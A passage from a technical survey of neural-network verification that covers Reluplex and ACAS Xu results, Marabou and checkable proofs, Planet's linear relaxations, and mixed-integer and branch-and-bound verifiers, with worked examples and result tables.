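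The 35 counterexamples to property 2 reflected a problem with the property itself. The networks are strongly biased towards repeating the previous advisory, so they may advise continuing a turn even when the intruder is far away. Katz and colleagues report that this behaviour was later judged acceptable.

Later tools have resolved some of the cases that Reluplex left open. *Quadratic Characterizations for Reachability Analysis of Neural Networks* (2026) verified properties 1, 3 and 4 for every network to which they apply, including the four for which Reluplex had timed out on property 1.

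### From correct advisories to safe flights

Each of the ten properties concerns a single advisory. Property 3 guarantees that the network will advise a turn when an intruder approaches from straight ahead, but not that the turn will prevent a collision. Whether it does also depends on how the aircraft moves and on later advisories, as with the controllers for the cart and the car.

Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, studied the networks and the aircraft's motion together as a closed loop. They rounded the positions, headings and speeds to a grid before passing them to the network, so that checking a region required only a finite number of network runs. They started from every situation in which the aircraft are at the same height and less than 500 feet apart, and worked backward one second at a time. At each step they computed which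 earlier states could have led there, and ran the networks to check whether they would have given the advisory needed for that transition. If such a path goes back to a distance of more than 60,760 feet, where the system is not yet active, the system fails to prevent that collision.

A path found this way might exist only because of the rounding, so Bak and Tran made the grid finer until they found collisions that also occur when the original networks run without rounding. The prototype networks failed even though the analysis assumed conditions easier than real flight: perfect sensors, aircraft that follow every advisory immediately, and an intruder that flies straight at constant speed. With tighter limits on the aircraft's own speed, Bak and Tran could prove that the version with rounding is safe.

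*Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (Boniol, Brunel and colleagues, 2026) compares five of the 45 networks with the tables they replace. The networks matched the tables on 92 to 99 percent of the states where the tables give "clear of conflict", but on only 57 to 70 percent of the states where they call for a turn. Some of the mismatch may come from changes in the tables, since Boniol and colleagues' tables contain about 450 million states in total, compared with 120 million in the table that Julian and colleagues compressed. Properties such as 3 and 4 only forbid "clear of conflict", so a network can satisfy them and still often choose a different turn from the table.

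### Robustness

Katz and colleagues also tested local robustness at five arbitrarily chosen inputs of one network. For three of them, the verification time rose with the distance δ.

| δ | Input 1 | Input 3 | Input 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01 | proved, 57 seconds | proved, 1 second | proved, 6 seconds |
| 0.025 | proved, 609 seconds | proved, 53 seconds | proved, 221 seconds |
| 0.05 | counterexample, 24 seconds | proved, 99 seconds | proved, 1,331 seconds |
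| 0.075 | counterexample, 239 seconds | proved, 436 seconds | proved, 4,344 seconds |
| 0.1 | counterexample, 135 seconds | proved, 863 seconds | proved, 14,560 seconds |

For input 5, increasing δ tenfold made the proof about 2,400 times slower. A larger box leaves more ReLUs unstable, so the search needs more splits. Reluplex found counterexamples in less time than it needed for the hardest proofs, since it can stop at the first counterexample.

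Katz and colleagues also defined *global robustness*, which requires that no output differ by more than ε between any two inputs at most δ apart. Reluplex can check this by running two copies of the network in one query, with their inputs constrained to be at most δ apart. This doubles the number of ReLUs, and the inputs can lie anywhere in the network's input range instead of in a small box. Katz and colleagues could prove global robustness only for small networks.

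Image classifiers posed another problem because Reluplex accepts only fully connected layers. *Conv-Reluplex*, by Xu, Li and colleagues, works around this for a network that classifies handwritten digits. The network begins with convolutional layers, which extract local features, and pooling layers, which keep only the largest value in each small window. Conv-Reluplex runs an image through these layers, then uses Reluplex to search for a counterexample among feature values close to those they produce.

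Such a counterexample is a list of feature values, so Xu and colleagues try to turn it back into an image. They reverse the pooling by lowering every value that exceeds the new maximum for its window. They reverse a convolution with a linear program that finds pixels that would produce the required features. If the linear program has no solution, no image matches those features, and they discard the counterexample. Reversing the pooling this way never raises a value, so it cannot reproduce a counterexample that needs a larger maximum than the window originally had. The finished image therefore needs a check on the whole network.

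For one image of a 6, Reluplex found no counterexample when each feature could change by up to 0.2. When the limit was 0.3, it found feature values that the network would classify as a 5. These limits apply to the features, not the pixels, so the result at 0.2 does not prove that the network is robust to small changes in the image.

Xu and colleagues then retrained the network with 300 of the altered images, made from 1s, 3s and 6s. Its accuracy rose from 0 to 99.65 percent on another 300 altered images and fell only from 94.98 to 94.89 percent on normal images. But the same procedure produced both sets of altered images, so the test does not show how the network would handle other kinds of changes. The network had a little over 4,000 ReLUs, and Xu and colleagues consider networks for large photographs out of reach.

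### Rounding errors

Reluplex is sound in exact arithmetic, but Katz and colleagues implemented it with floating-point numbers. A large query can take millions of pivots, and exact fractions would have made each one at least ten times slower.

To limit its accumulated error, Reluplex measured it every 5,000 pivots. It inserted the current values of the non-basic variables into the original equations and added up how far the results differed from the stored values of the basic variables. If the total exceeded 10⁻⁶, it rebuilt the current equations from the original ones with a much shorter series of pivots. Most experiments needed at most two such repairs. Katz and colleagues say that these checks and repairs increase confidence in the answers but do not guarantee soundness.

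Running the network on the supposed counterexample exposes a wrong SAT answer, but a wrong UNSAT answer is harder to detect because it provides no input to test. Katz and colleagues suggested that a future version of Reluplex could produce proofs for another program to check, and later researchers took up this idea.

### Marabou

Marabou, released in 2019, began as a complete rewrite of Reluplex. *Marabou 2.0* (Wu, Isac and colleagues, 2024) describes a later version that supports more than ten kinds of non-linear constraint, including the sigmoid, and no longer uses the Reluplex procedure by default.

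DeepSoI, the procedure that replaced it, works on all the ReLUs together, because repairing one at a time can make others worse, as in the circular search above. It adds up how far each ReLU's output is from the correct value for its input, and tries to reduce the total, partly by random changes, within a linear relaxation of the network. If the total reaches zero, DeepSoI has found a counterexample. If the search stalls, Marabou splits on the ReLU that it estimates has the largest effect on the total.

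Marabou also carries out splits more efficiently. For each ReLU it adds a variable a = h − z, which is never negative. The ReLU is active when a = 0, so Marabou can choose that phase by setting the upper bound of a to 0, without adding an equation. Wu and colleagues report that this change cut the running time of the simplex part by more than half. On 745 queries from four applications, version 2.0 was at least twice as fast as an early version on 428 and at least ten times as fast on 263. Its median peak memory use was 57 megabytes, compared with 604 for the early version.

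One of these applications resembles the bounded model checking of the cart and pole. To check whether a robot could get stuck in a loop, researchers encoded several copies of its controller, one for each time step, and required the last state to equal the first. Marabou found loops where gradient-based methods found none, and some of these loops also occurred with the real robot.

Marabou came second in the 2023 VNN-COMP, the international competition for neural network verifiers. But tools based on bound propagation, a more precise relative of interval arithmetic, have won every recent edition, according to *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding* (2026). Marabou now also uses bound propagation at every stage of its search.

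### Proofs that another program can check

Marabou can produce a certificate for an UNSAT answer. Take the network for y = |x| again, with x in [0, 1], and suppose that a counterexample needs y ≥ 1.5. In the case where the first ReLU is active and the second inactive, the equations include

y − h₁ − h₂ = 0 and h₁ − x = 0.

Adding the equations gives y − h₂ − x = 0. But y is at least 1.5, h₂ is 0 and x is at most 1, so the left side is at least 0.5, a contradiction that rules out the case. The certificate is the list of multipliers for the equations, here 1 and 1. Checking the multipliers takes only a little arithmetic, even if finding them takes a long search. Farkas' lemma, a result from linear programming, guarantees that such multipliers exist whenever a linear problem of this kind has no solution.

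A full proof is a tree that branches at every split and has a certificate at the end of every branch. Its size therefore depends on the number of splits, and *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) points out that this number can grow exponentially with the number of neurons. Wu and colleagues report that Marabou produced proofs for 113 of 180 ACAS Xu queries, with more than 1.46 million certificates in total. Marabou's own checker accepted more than 99.99 percent of them, and an SMT solver confirmed the rest.

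That checker also uses floating-point arithmetic, according to *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025), so it shares a weakness with the solver it checks. PICID, the verifier that Isac, Refaeli and colleagues built on top of Marabou, avoids this weakness by having an independent program, Carcara, check its proofs with arithmetic of unlimited precision. PICID writes these proofs in a standard format for SMT solvers.

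PICID also uses the certificates to speed up the search. The bounds in a contradiction show which splits caused it, and PICID learns a clause from them, as a SAT solver does. Isac and colleagues tested this on 180 ACAS Xu queries with a limit of 90 minutes each. They compared it with NeuralSAT, which combines a similar search with bound propagation.

| Verifier | SAT | UNSAT | UNSAT answers with a fully checked proof |
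| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Marabou, with proofs in the standard format | 40 | 82 | 82 |
| PICID | 42 | 95 | 94 |
| PICID on 16 processor cores | 45 | 110 | 98 |
| NeuralSAT | 45 | 135 | 58 |

NeuralSAT answered every query but produced far fewer checked proofs. It gave no proof for 55 of its UNSAT answers, and the checker ran out of time or memory on another 22. NeuralSAT's proofs also leave out more detail, and its checker relies on floating-point arithmetic.

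On another set of queries, about controllers with 64 to 198 neurons, the independent checker, Carcara, rejected PICID's proofs for two UNSAT answers. PICID wrongly answered UNSAT to a third query, to which Marabou had answered SAT. PICID had marked some steps of that proof as unproved, which showed where the error might lie. The proofs do not cover how PICID simplifies a query before the search begins, so a mistake there could still go unnoticed.

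## Planet and the linear relaxation of the whole network, 2017

Until a general-purpose SMT solver fixes a ReLU's phase, its arithmetic part has very little information linking the ReLU's output to its input, so the solver may have to fix many phases before it finds a contradiction. Ehlers's verifier Planet, which appeared in the same year as Reluplex, added linear constraints for every undecided ReLU from the start. Together these constraints form a relaxation of the whole network, which a linear program can use to reject a combination of phases after only a few have been fixed. Ehlers (2019) explained in the lecture slides *Safety and Reliability for Learning Systems* that the either-or choices make such problems hard in practice, so the linear solver should do as much of the work as possible.

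### The triangle relaxation

Take a ReLU with input c and output d, and suppose that c lies between known bounds l and u. If l is negative and u is positive, the ReLU is unstable. Its graph runs flat from (l, 0) to (0, 0) and then rises to (u, u). The smallest convex region that contains this graph is the triangle with those three points as corners. Two of its sides are the graph itself, which gives the constraints

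d ≥ 0 and d ≥ c.

The third side joins (l, 0) to (u, u). It has slope u/(u − l), so

d ≤ u(c − l)/(u − l).

For l = −1 and u = 3, an input of 1 gives a true output of 1, while the triangle allows anything from 1 to 1.5. Reluplex also relaxes its ReLUs, but more loosely. *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (Bunel, Lu and colleagues, 2019) reports that its only upper limit is d ≤ u, which here allows outputs up to 3.

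In the two-ReLU network for y = |x|, with x in [−1, 1], both ReLUs have inputs between −1 and 1. The upper sides of their triangles are

h₁ ≤ (x + 1)/2 and h₂ ≤ (−x + 1)/2.

Adding the two constraints cancels x and leaves y ≤ 1, which is the true maximum. Interval arithmetic gave y ≤ 2, and improving that bound required splitting the interval. The triangles need no split because both constraints contain x, so h₁ and h₂ cannot both be large.

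The relaxation still allows points that the network never produces. At x = 0 it permits h₁ = h₂ = 0.5 and therefore y = 1, although |0| = 0. The network does satisfy a property such as "y is below 0.9 whenever x lies in [−0.5, 0.5]", but the verifier could not prove it with these triangles unless it recomputed them for the smaller interval. Fixing the phase of the ReLU on x removes the false point. An active ReLU gives h₁ = x and an inactive one gives h₁ = 0, so h₁ is 0 at x = 0 in both phases. Since h₂ is at most 0.5 there, y is also at most 0.5.

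The triangle is the tightest convex relaxation of a ReLU when only the range of its input c is known. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) derives a tighter one from the ranges of the values that add up to c. *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (2019) found that even the best relaxation of each layer by itself leaves loose bounds, so a complete verifier still has to split the problem into cases.

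### Tighter bounds from repeated linear programs

The area of the triangle is −lu/2, so halving both bounds removes three quarters of it. Planet therefore tightens the bounds before it starts to search. It computes initial bounds with interval arithmetic and uses them to build the triangles. It then solves two linear programs for every node, one to minimize the node's value and one to maximize it. The new bounds give smaller triangles, which may give still tighter bounds, so Planet repeats the process.

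These linear programs also include the conditions that a counterexample must meet. The resulting bounds are tighter because they hold only for counterexamples, not for every allowed input. If the linear program has no solution, the property is true and no search is necessary. This happens for y = |x| when a counterexample needs y ≥ 1.5.

The 2019 slides work through a slightly larger case. Two inputs x₁ and x₂ lie in [0, 1], and

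y = ReLU(3x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(−x₁ + 2x₂).

The query asks for an input with y ≥ 2.5.

| Quantity | Interval arithmetic | After one round of linear programs | After another round, with the first ReLU active |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| x₁ | 0 to 1 | 0.31 to 1 | 0.68 to 1 |
| input of the first ReLU | −1 to 3 | −0.05 to 3 | 1.04 to 3 |
| input of the second ReLU | −1 to 2 | −1 to 1.69 | −1 to 1.32 |
| y | 0 to 5 | 2.5 to 3.58 | 2.5 to 3.26 |

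After the first round, the lower bound on the first ReLU's input is still just below zero, but the linear programs also show that its output must be at least 0.709. An inactive ReLU outputs 0, so this one must be active in every counterexample, and Planet can replace its triangle with the exact equation. The second ReLU stays unstable, so the search has to determine its phase. The input x₁ = x₂ = 1 is a counterexample, with y = 3.

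### Choosing phases with a SAT solver

For the search, Ehlers modified an existing SAT solver, MiniSat, and connected it to GLPK, a free linear programming solver. Each phase of each ReLU has its own true-or-false variable. Planet repeats these steps:

1. The SAT solver works out which phases follow from its clauses.
2. Planet passes the known ranges through the network to find further phases that must follow. This takes time proportional to the size of the network, far less than a linear program.
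3. If nothing more follows, GLPK checks whether the relaxation has a solution when the ReLUs with a chosen phase use their exact equations.
4. If it has none, Planet adds a clause that forbids the conflicting phases, and the SAT solver backs up. Otherwise the SAT solver chooses another phase.

Once every ReLU has a fixed phase, no triangles remain and the linear program describes the network exactly, so any solution is a counterexample. If the clauses become unsatisfiable, the answer is UNSAT. Planet would be sound and complete with exact arithmetic, but like Reluplex it uses floating point. Ehlers used a safety margin of 0.0001 in comparisons and reports that the results never differed from those of Yices, an SMT solver with exact arithmetic.

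The clauses in step 4 are much more useful if they are short. Suppose the SAT solver has chosen 20 phases when the linear program fails. A clause that forbids all 20 together rules out about one in a million of the possible combinations. If two of the phases are enough to cause the failure, a clause with only those two rules out a quarter of the combinations.

Planet finds short clauses by *elastic filtering*, a method that John Chinneck and Erik Dravnieks published in 1991. It loosens the constraints of each chosen phase by a *slack*, an amount by which the solution may violate them, and asks the linear program for the smallest weighted sum of slacks. Say that three phases require x ≥ 0.6, x ≤ 0.2 and z ≥ 0. The loosened constraints are

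x ≥ 0.6 − s₁, x ≤ 0.2 + s₂, z ≥ −s₃.

With equal weights, the smallest possible sum is 0.4, and one solution is s₁ = 0.4 with the others at 0. Planet makes the constraint with the largest slack strict again by setting s₁ to 0, then solves again. Now s₂ has to be 0.4. When Planet makes that constraint strict too, there is no solution, so x ≥ 0.6 and x ≤ 0.2 contradict each other on their own. The clause includes the phases for these two constraints but not the one for z.

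Every pass requires solving another linear program. PICID avoids this by taking its clauses from certificates. On UNSAT queries that both tools solved, Isac and colleagues found that PICID was on average 2.3 to 5 times as fast as Marabou producing the same kind of proof. They did not include Planet in the comparison.

Planet also gets information from a linear program that has a solution. It looks for a solution in which the undecided ReLUs have small outputs, which pushes them onto the lower sides of their triangles, where the values match the ReLU function. In practice many ReLUs end up there. Planet records their phases as compatible with the relaxation, and needs no new linear program if the SAT solver later chooses some of these phases. If the outputs cannot all be zero, at least one undecided ReLU must be active, and Planet adds a clause that requires this.

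NeuralSAT still uses this division of labour, pairing clause learning with a relaxation of the network, according to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026).

### Max-pooling

Reluplex does not accept *max-pooling* units, which output the largest of their inputs, so users must rewrite each one with ReLUs, for example as max(a, b) = b + ReLU(a − b). This adds units and weakens the relaxation. *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* (2023) shows that if a and b lie in [0, 1], the triangle relaxation of the ReLU allows a value of 1.5 for max(a, b) at a = b = 1, where the actual value is 1.

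Planet handles max-pooling directly. For inputs c₁ to cₖ with lower bounds l₁ to lₖ, the output d satisfies

d ≥ cᵢ for every i, and d ≤ (c₁ − l₁) + … + (cₖ − lₖ) + L,

where L is the largest of the lower bounds. The upper limit is valid because none of the terms in brackets is negative. The term for the largest input, plus that input's own lower bound, already equals d.

For two inputs in [0, 1], the limit is d ≤ c₁ + c₂. This is exact when either input is 0, but allows d = 2 when both are 1. Ehlers calls these the tightest linear constraints possible, which is true only if one ignores the inputs' upper bounds. Here those upper bounds also imply d ≤ 1, which interval arithmetic supplies.

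A max-pooling unit has one phase for each input, depending on which is the largest. Passing ranges through the network can settle some of these phases without a linear program. For example, a max-pooling unit might take the outputs of two ReLUs, the second of which is always at least 0.1. If the SAT solver makes the first ReLU inactive, its output is 0, so the max-pooling unit must select the second.

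### Predicting vehicle collisions

Ehlers's first test was a network that predicts whether two vehicles on curved paths will collide. It takes six inputs: the relative position in two directions, the other vehicle's speed and starting direction, and how fast each vehicle turns. It has a layer of 40 linear units, a layer of max-pooling units with four inputs each, 19 ReLUs and two outputs. A simulator produced 3,000 training examples. In 86 of 100 attempts, training produced a network that classified all 3,000 correctly.

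Ehlers then searched for the largest ε at which the network was locally robust around each of 100 examples. Each search started with the range from 0 to 0.05 and halved it until it was narrower than 0.002, which took five queries per example and 500 in total. Halving narrows the range around the ε where robustness fails, so some queries are very close to the border between SAT and UNSAT.

Ehlers compared Planet with Yices and with Gurobi, the commercial solver from the Reluplex tests, allowing one hour per query. On the plain encoding, Yices and Gurobi were both too slow for practical use, but adding the linear constraints from Planet's relaxation made them much faster. Yices was still slower than Planet, while Gurobi was now slightly faster in most cases. This did not surprise Ehlers, because Planet spends most of its time solving linear programs with GLPK, which is much less optimized than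 Gurobi. The relaxation seems to matter more here than Planet's own search, since a standard solver did at least as well with the same constraints.

The collision network is too small to distinguish between the better verifiers. When Bunel and colleagues reran the 500 queries, most of the tools they tried, including Reluplex, solved each one within about ten seconds.

Planet starts each of the five queries for an example from scratch, although they differ only in ε. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues, 2026) instead keeps the clauses from one query to the next. If a combination of phases is impossible in a large box around the input, it is also impossible in any smaller box inside it. Clauses therefore carry over from a larger ε to a smaller one, but not in the other direction. Elsaleh and colleagues added this to Marabou and searched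 for the largest safe ε around 1,000 digit images. The average time fell from 316 to 234 seconds, and the number of searches that finished rose from 160 to 185. On another task, in which the verifier repeatedly cut the input region in half, reusing clauses made the verifier 1.9 times as fast.

### Recognizing handwritten digits

The second test used a simplified version of LeNet with an accuracy of 95.05 percent. Ehlers reports 1,341 nodes and 2¹⁶² phase combinations, but the layers listed in the paper imply 1,357 nodes and 2²¹⁰ combinations. Most of the nodes, namely 784 input pixels and 507 linear units in the convolutional layer, have no phases. Only the 48 max-pooling units, with 16 inputs each, and the 18 ReLUs can make the problem hard. Counting only these units, the network is not obviously larger than the ACAS Xu networks, which have 300 ReLUs each.

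The goal of one group of queries was to find any image that the network scores as a 2 by a margin of at least δ over every other digit. Another group tested whether adding noise to an image of a 3 could make the network classify it as a 4, with the pixels near the edge of the image held fixed.

| Query | Result | Time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| a 2 with margin 20 | image found | 4 minutes 25 seconds |
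| a 2 with margin 30 | image found | 32 minutes 35 seconds |
| a 2 with margin 35 | timeout | 4 hours |
| a 2 with margin 50 | no such image | 4 minutes 41 seconds |
| each pixel changes by up to 8% | never a 4 | 1 minute 47 seconds |
| each pixel changes by up to 12% | timeout | 4 hours |
| noise differs by at most 5% between neighbouring pixels | never a 4 | 9 minutes 2 seconds |

The margin queries were hardest near the largest margin the network can reach, which lies between 30 and 50. Pulina and Tacchella's robot arm showed the same pattern on a much smaller scale. For noise, Planet completed the proof at 8 percent in two minutes but could not settle the query at 12 percent in four hours. The conflict clauses in its output were long, so each contradiction ruled out only a small part of the search.

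The last query models stains on scanned paper, which change gradually from one pixel to the next. It limits the noise at each pixel only relative to its neighbours. Because the edge is fixed, the noise can grow to about half of the full brightness range in the centre of the image. Planet still finished in nine minutes, probably because the constraints between neighbours allow far fewer combinations of changes. Planet can handle this query because it accepts any linear constraints on the inputs, not only boxes. All three noise queries concern a single image and a single wrong digit, so none of the proofs establishes full local robustness.

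### The cost of one linear program

Ehlers had simplified LeNet because the original was too large. On the original network, solving one linear program to compute a lower bound for a single node took more than 30 minutes. Planet solves two such programs for every node in each round before the search begins. Ehlers acknowledged that DLV could handle much larger networks, but it could not check general properties.

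Ehlers also noted that Planet had no specialized rule for choosing which phase to fix next. Bunel and colleagues add that Planet builds its triangles once and does not recompute them for the smaller ranges that apply after a split. They tested a version that recomputed them, with the same relaxation and splits on ReLUs. It took 1.69 seconds per subproblem, compared with Planet's 1.5 milliseconds, but it solved many more ACAS Xu queries because it needed far fewer subproblems. It also used Gurobi instead of GLPK, which accounts for some of the difference.

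On digit classifiers with more than a thousand ReLUs, recomputing every bound was too slow. Bunel and colleagues selected queries that a mixed-integer solver could settle within 100 seconds. Planet, Reluplex and the version with recomputed triangles solved none of them in the same time. Solving one linear program took 0.17 seconds on a network with 1,226 ReLUs and more than 2 seconds on one with 4,804.

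Ehlers proposed changing the networks as well as the verifier. Developers who want another activation function, such as the *exponential linear unit*, which curves smoothly for negative inputs, could train with it first, then replace it with an approximation made of ReLUs, train a little longer to recover the lost accuracy, and verify the result. The proof would apply only to the final ReLU network, so the developers would have to deploy that one. Ehlers wrote that this was not common practice in 2017 but might become so as verification improved.

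## Mixed-integer programming and branch and bound, 2017 to 2020

In 2017 several research groups encoded entire ReLU networks as mixed-integer linear programs (MILPs), in which some variables must be whole numbers. They used commercial solvers for the search, such as Gurobi, which had been about as fast as Planet in Ehlers's collision tests.

### One 0/1 variable for each ReLU

Take a ReLU with input z and output y, where z lies between known bounds l < 0 and u > 0. A variable a, which must be 0 or 1, records the phase. Four constraints then describe the ReLU exactly:

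y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ ua, y ≤ z − l(1 − a).

If a = 1, the last constraint becomes y ≤ z. Together with y ≥ z, this gives y = z, and y ≥ 0 rules out negative inputs, so the ReLU is active. If a = 0, the third constraint becomes y ≤ 0. The output must be 0, and y ≥ z rules out positive inputs, so the ReLU is inactive.

An MILP solver begins by letting a take any value from 0 to 1, which leaves an ordinary linear program. As a grows, the limit ua rises and the limit z − l(1 − a) falls. The output can be largest where the two are equal, at a = (z − l)/(u − l), and this gives

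y ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l),

the upper side of Planet's triangle. For l = −1, u = 3 and z = 1, a is 0.5 and y can reach 1.5. If the linear program does not settle the question, the solver picks an a with a fractional value and solves two new problems, one with a = 0 and one with a = 1.

The encoding is exact for any valid bounds, but loose bounds weaken the relaxation. With bounds of −1,000 and 1,000 instead of −1 and 3, the upper limit on y at z = 1 rises from 1.5 to 500.5, so the linear program barely constrains the ReLU until the solver fixes a. Large constants can also cause wrong answers. If the constant is 10,000, a solver that accepts a = 0.00001 as close enough to 0 lets an inactive ReLU output 0.1. Bunel and colleagues blame large constants for false counterexamples that Gurobi returned on the vehicle-collision network.

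A ReLU whose bounds already determine its phase needs no 0/1 variable at all.

### The first MILP verifiers

Lomuscio and Maganti (2017), in *An approach to reachability analysis for feed-forward ReLU neural networks*, encoded every ReLU with the same large constant and solved the resulting mixed-integer program with Gurobi. Their main example was again a pole on a cart. The network had three hidden layers of 16 ReLUs and output one score for pushing the cart left and one for pushing it right. They checked single decisions and did not model the cart's motion.

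Gurobi proved three properties. One was that the score for pushing right is at least 100 higher whenever the pole leans 4 to 5 degrees to the right, the cart is near the centre and both move slowly. It refuted a fourth, that the score for pushing right is at least 10 higher when the cart is near the left end of the track. Lomuscio and Maganti concluded that the controller pushes the wrong way there, but the counterexample shows only that the lead was below 10, so the controller may still have pushed right.

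| Task | Hidden ReLUs | 0/1 variables | Time per query (seconds) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| cart and pole | 48 | 31 to 42 | at most 0.04 |
| swinging pendulum | 96 | 41 to 48 | 0.02 to 0.65 |
| Mountain Car | 240 | 115 to 118 | 0.02 to 0.06 |
| two-link pendulum | 232 | 152 to 192 | 0.48 to 47 |
| classifying news articles | 512 | 526 | 40 |
| last layers of a digit classifier | 128 | 128 | 8.5 |

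Lomuscio and Maganti wrote that their method handles more than 500 ReLUs with ease, compared with 300 for Reluplex. The comparison favors their method, because their network with 512 ReLUs had a single hidden layer, while Reluplex had proved properties of networks with six. They also fixed all but 50 of the network's 1,000 inputs and searched for an input that they already knew existed.

In *Maximum Resilience of Artificial Neural Networks*, Cheng, Nührenberg and Ruess (2017) looked for the smallest change to any confidently classified input that could confuse the network, a harder problem than local robustness, which concerns only one input. They measured a change by adding up its size in every coordinate. An input counted as confidently classified if the network made its label at least α times as probable as every other label, and the network counted as confused once two other labels were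 at least as probable as the original.

They used the solver CPLEX and computed a separate constant for each ReLU with interval arithmetic. For harder cases, they found still smaller constants by solving a small MILP for each neuron, covering only the two layers before it. They also set CPLEX to fix the phases of early layers first, because those phases influence all later ones.

To test these measures, they ran ten checks around single images on a digit classifier with four hidden layers of 50 neurons. With a limit of one hour per check, CPLEX finished three with a constant of 10,000 everywhere, four with constants from interval arithmetic, and eight with the small MILPs and the fixed order. Four of those eight were proofs that neither simpler version completed, and each took 54 to 128 seconds. The preparation slowed down easy checks. One counterexample took 2.7 seconds to find without it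 and 46 seconds with it.

Answering the question about all inputs was feasible only for smaller networks. With 15 hidden neurons, it took at most 1.5 seconds. For networks with 70 hidden neurons that choose manoeuvres in simulated traffic, it took between 86 seconds and 37 minutes with 360 parallel threads. The fastest of these runs set α to 78, which limits the analysis to inputs on which the network is at least 78 times as confident in its choice as in any other. Cheng and colleagues acknowledged that their method sometimes depends on such high values.

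### Tightening bounds only where it helps

Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, whose final version appeared in 2019, put most of the computation into the bounds. Their verifier gives every ReLU its own l and u, valid for the inputs that the query allows, and stops refining them as soon as further work cannot improve the encoding. They call this *progressive bounds tightening*:

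1. Interval arithmetic gives rough bounds on the ReLU's input.
2. If these determine the phase, the verifier moves on. A range of −7 to −2 already means that the output is 0, and a narrower range would add nothing.
3. Otherwise a linear program computes a better upper bound. If it is zero or less, the ReLU is inactive.
4. If the phase is still open, a second linear program computes a better lower bound. The ReLU gets a 0/1 variable only if its input can still be both positive and negative.

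The verifier also drops a wrong label from the problem if its highest possible score is below the lowest possible score of another label, because the network can then never predict that wrong label.

Tjeng and colleagues measured the effect of each idea by removing one at a time. They tested the local robustness of a digit classifier with 4,804 ReLUs, where each pixel could change by up to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. The times are averages per image.

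| Version | Computing bounds (seconds) | Solving the MILP (seconds) | Images undecided |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| complete verifier | 3.44 | 0.08 | none |
| linear programs for every ReLU, without interval arithmetic first | 7.66 | 0.11 | none |
| bounds valid for all images, not just those near the one in question | 1.49, after an hour of preparation | 56.47 | 0.47% |
| the larger of −l and u in place of both | 4,465 | 133 | 3% |

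The complete verifier spends 98 percent of its time computing bounds, and for more than 95 percent of the images the solver then needs no split. The last version, which uses one constant per ReLU as several earlier MILP verifiers did, takes about 1,300 times as long. Replacing Gurobi with the free solvers Cbc and GLPK has a much smaller effect, raising the average time from 3.5 seconds to 19 and 36 seconds respectively.

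Tjeng and colleagues also showed that small MILPs give correct bounds even if the solver is stopped early, correcting a claim by Cheng and colleagues that the solver must finish. A solver maximizing a neuron's value always keeps an upper limit on what the unexplored cases could reach, so stopping it early only makes the bound looser.

### Results on networks with up to 107,496 ReLUs

Tjeng and colleagues then checked every test image on a range of classifiers, with a 20-minute limit for each MILP. The networks' developers had trained them to be robust, either on counterexamples or by minimizing a computed bound on the worst error within the neighbourhood. The tests allowed changes of 0.1 per pixel for the digit networks below, 2/255 for the smaller photograph network and 8/255 for the larger.

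| Images | Training | ReLUs | Unstable ReLUs, average | Time per image (seconds) | Images undecided |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| digits | on counterexamples | 400 | 55 | 3.7 | none |
| digits | bound (semidefinite program) | 500 | 298 | 312 | 16.45% |
| digits | bound (linear program) | 4,804 | 121 | 3.5 | none |
| digits | on counterexamples | 4,804 | 546 | 136 | 3.00% |
| digits | bound (linear program) | 48,064 | 312 | 46 | 0.01% |
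| photographs | bound (linear program) | 6,244 | 371 | 22 | 0.36% |
| photographs | bound (linear program) | 107,496 | 1,906 | 15 | 0.31% |

The hardest network to verify was one of the smallest. More than half of its 500 ReLUs were unstable, and the verifier could not rule out any wrong labels before the search. In the largest network, fewer than 2 percent of the ReLUs were unstable, and the verifier ruled out about seven of the nine wrong labels before the search. Training alone also made a large difference. The two networks with 4,804 ReLUs have the same architecture, but one took almost 40 times as long to verify as the other.

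The network with 107,496 ReLUs also mislabels 73 percent of the test images, and these need no search because each is its own counterexample. The verifier proved robustness for 22.4 percent of the test images and found counterexamples for another 4.4 percent. This left undecided only about 1 percent of the images that the network labels correctly.

For the smaller digit network with linear-program training, the verifier settled all 10,000 test images in about ten hours on eight processors and found that exactly 4.38 percent were either mislabelled or had a counterexample. Projected gradient descent, an ordinary attack that searches for counterexamples by following the network's slope, missed some of them and gave a figure of 4.11 percent. On a network trained to withstand changes of 0.4, it gave 39 percent when the true figure was 49 percent.

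Tjeng and colleagues report that their verifier was 100 to 1,000 times as fast as Reluplex at finding the nearest counterexample. They compared the two on digit classifiers with only two or three hidden layers of 20 ReLUs, and took the Reluplex times from another group's paper.

They also made the difficult network with 500 ReLUs easier to verify by setting to zero the smallest 80 percent of the weights in its first layer and the smallest 25 percent in its second. The share of mislabelled test images rose only from 4.18 to 4.22 percent, while the share of undecided images fell from 16 to 3 percent. As with Ehlers's proposal to replace smooth activation functions, the proofs hold only for the altered network.

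### A common loop

Reluplex, Planet and MILP solvers come from different research traditions, but Bunel and colleagues showed that all three carry out *branch and bound*, a search that bounds a problem with a relaxation and splits it when the bound is too loose to decide. They first add layers to the network so that the property becomes "the output is positive for every allowed input". The verifier then has to determine whether the smallest possible output is positive:

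1. Put the whole problem on a list.
2. Take a problem from the list and split it into parts.
3. In each part, look for an input with a negative output. If there is one, it is a counterexample and the answer is SAT.
4. Compute a lower bound on the output in each part with a relaxation. If the bound is positive, discard the part. Otherwise add it to the list.
5. Repeat from step 2. If the list becomes empty, the answer is UNSAT.

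The interval split that proved y < 1.5 for the two-ReLU network is a small example of this loop. It raises the lower bound on 1.5 − y from −0.5 to 0.5 on each half, so the loop discards both halves and the list is empty.

| Method | Relaxation | Choice of split | Pruning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reluplex | each unstable ReLU's output is at most u | a ReLU that has needed many repairs | relaxation has no solution; conflict analysis |
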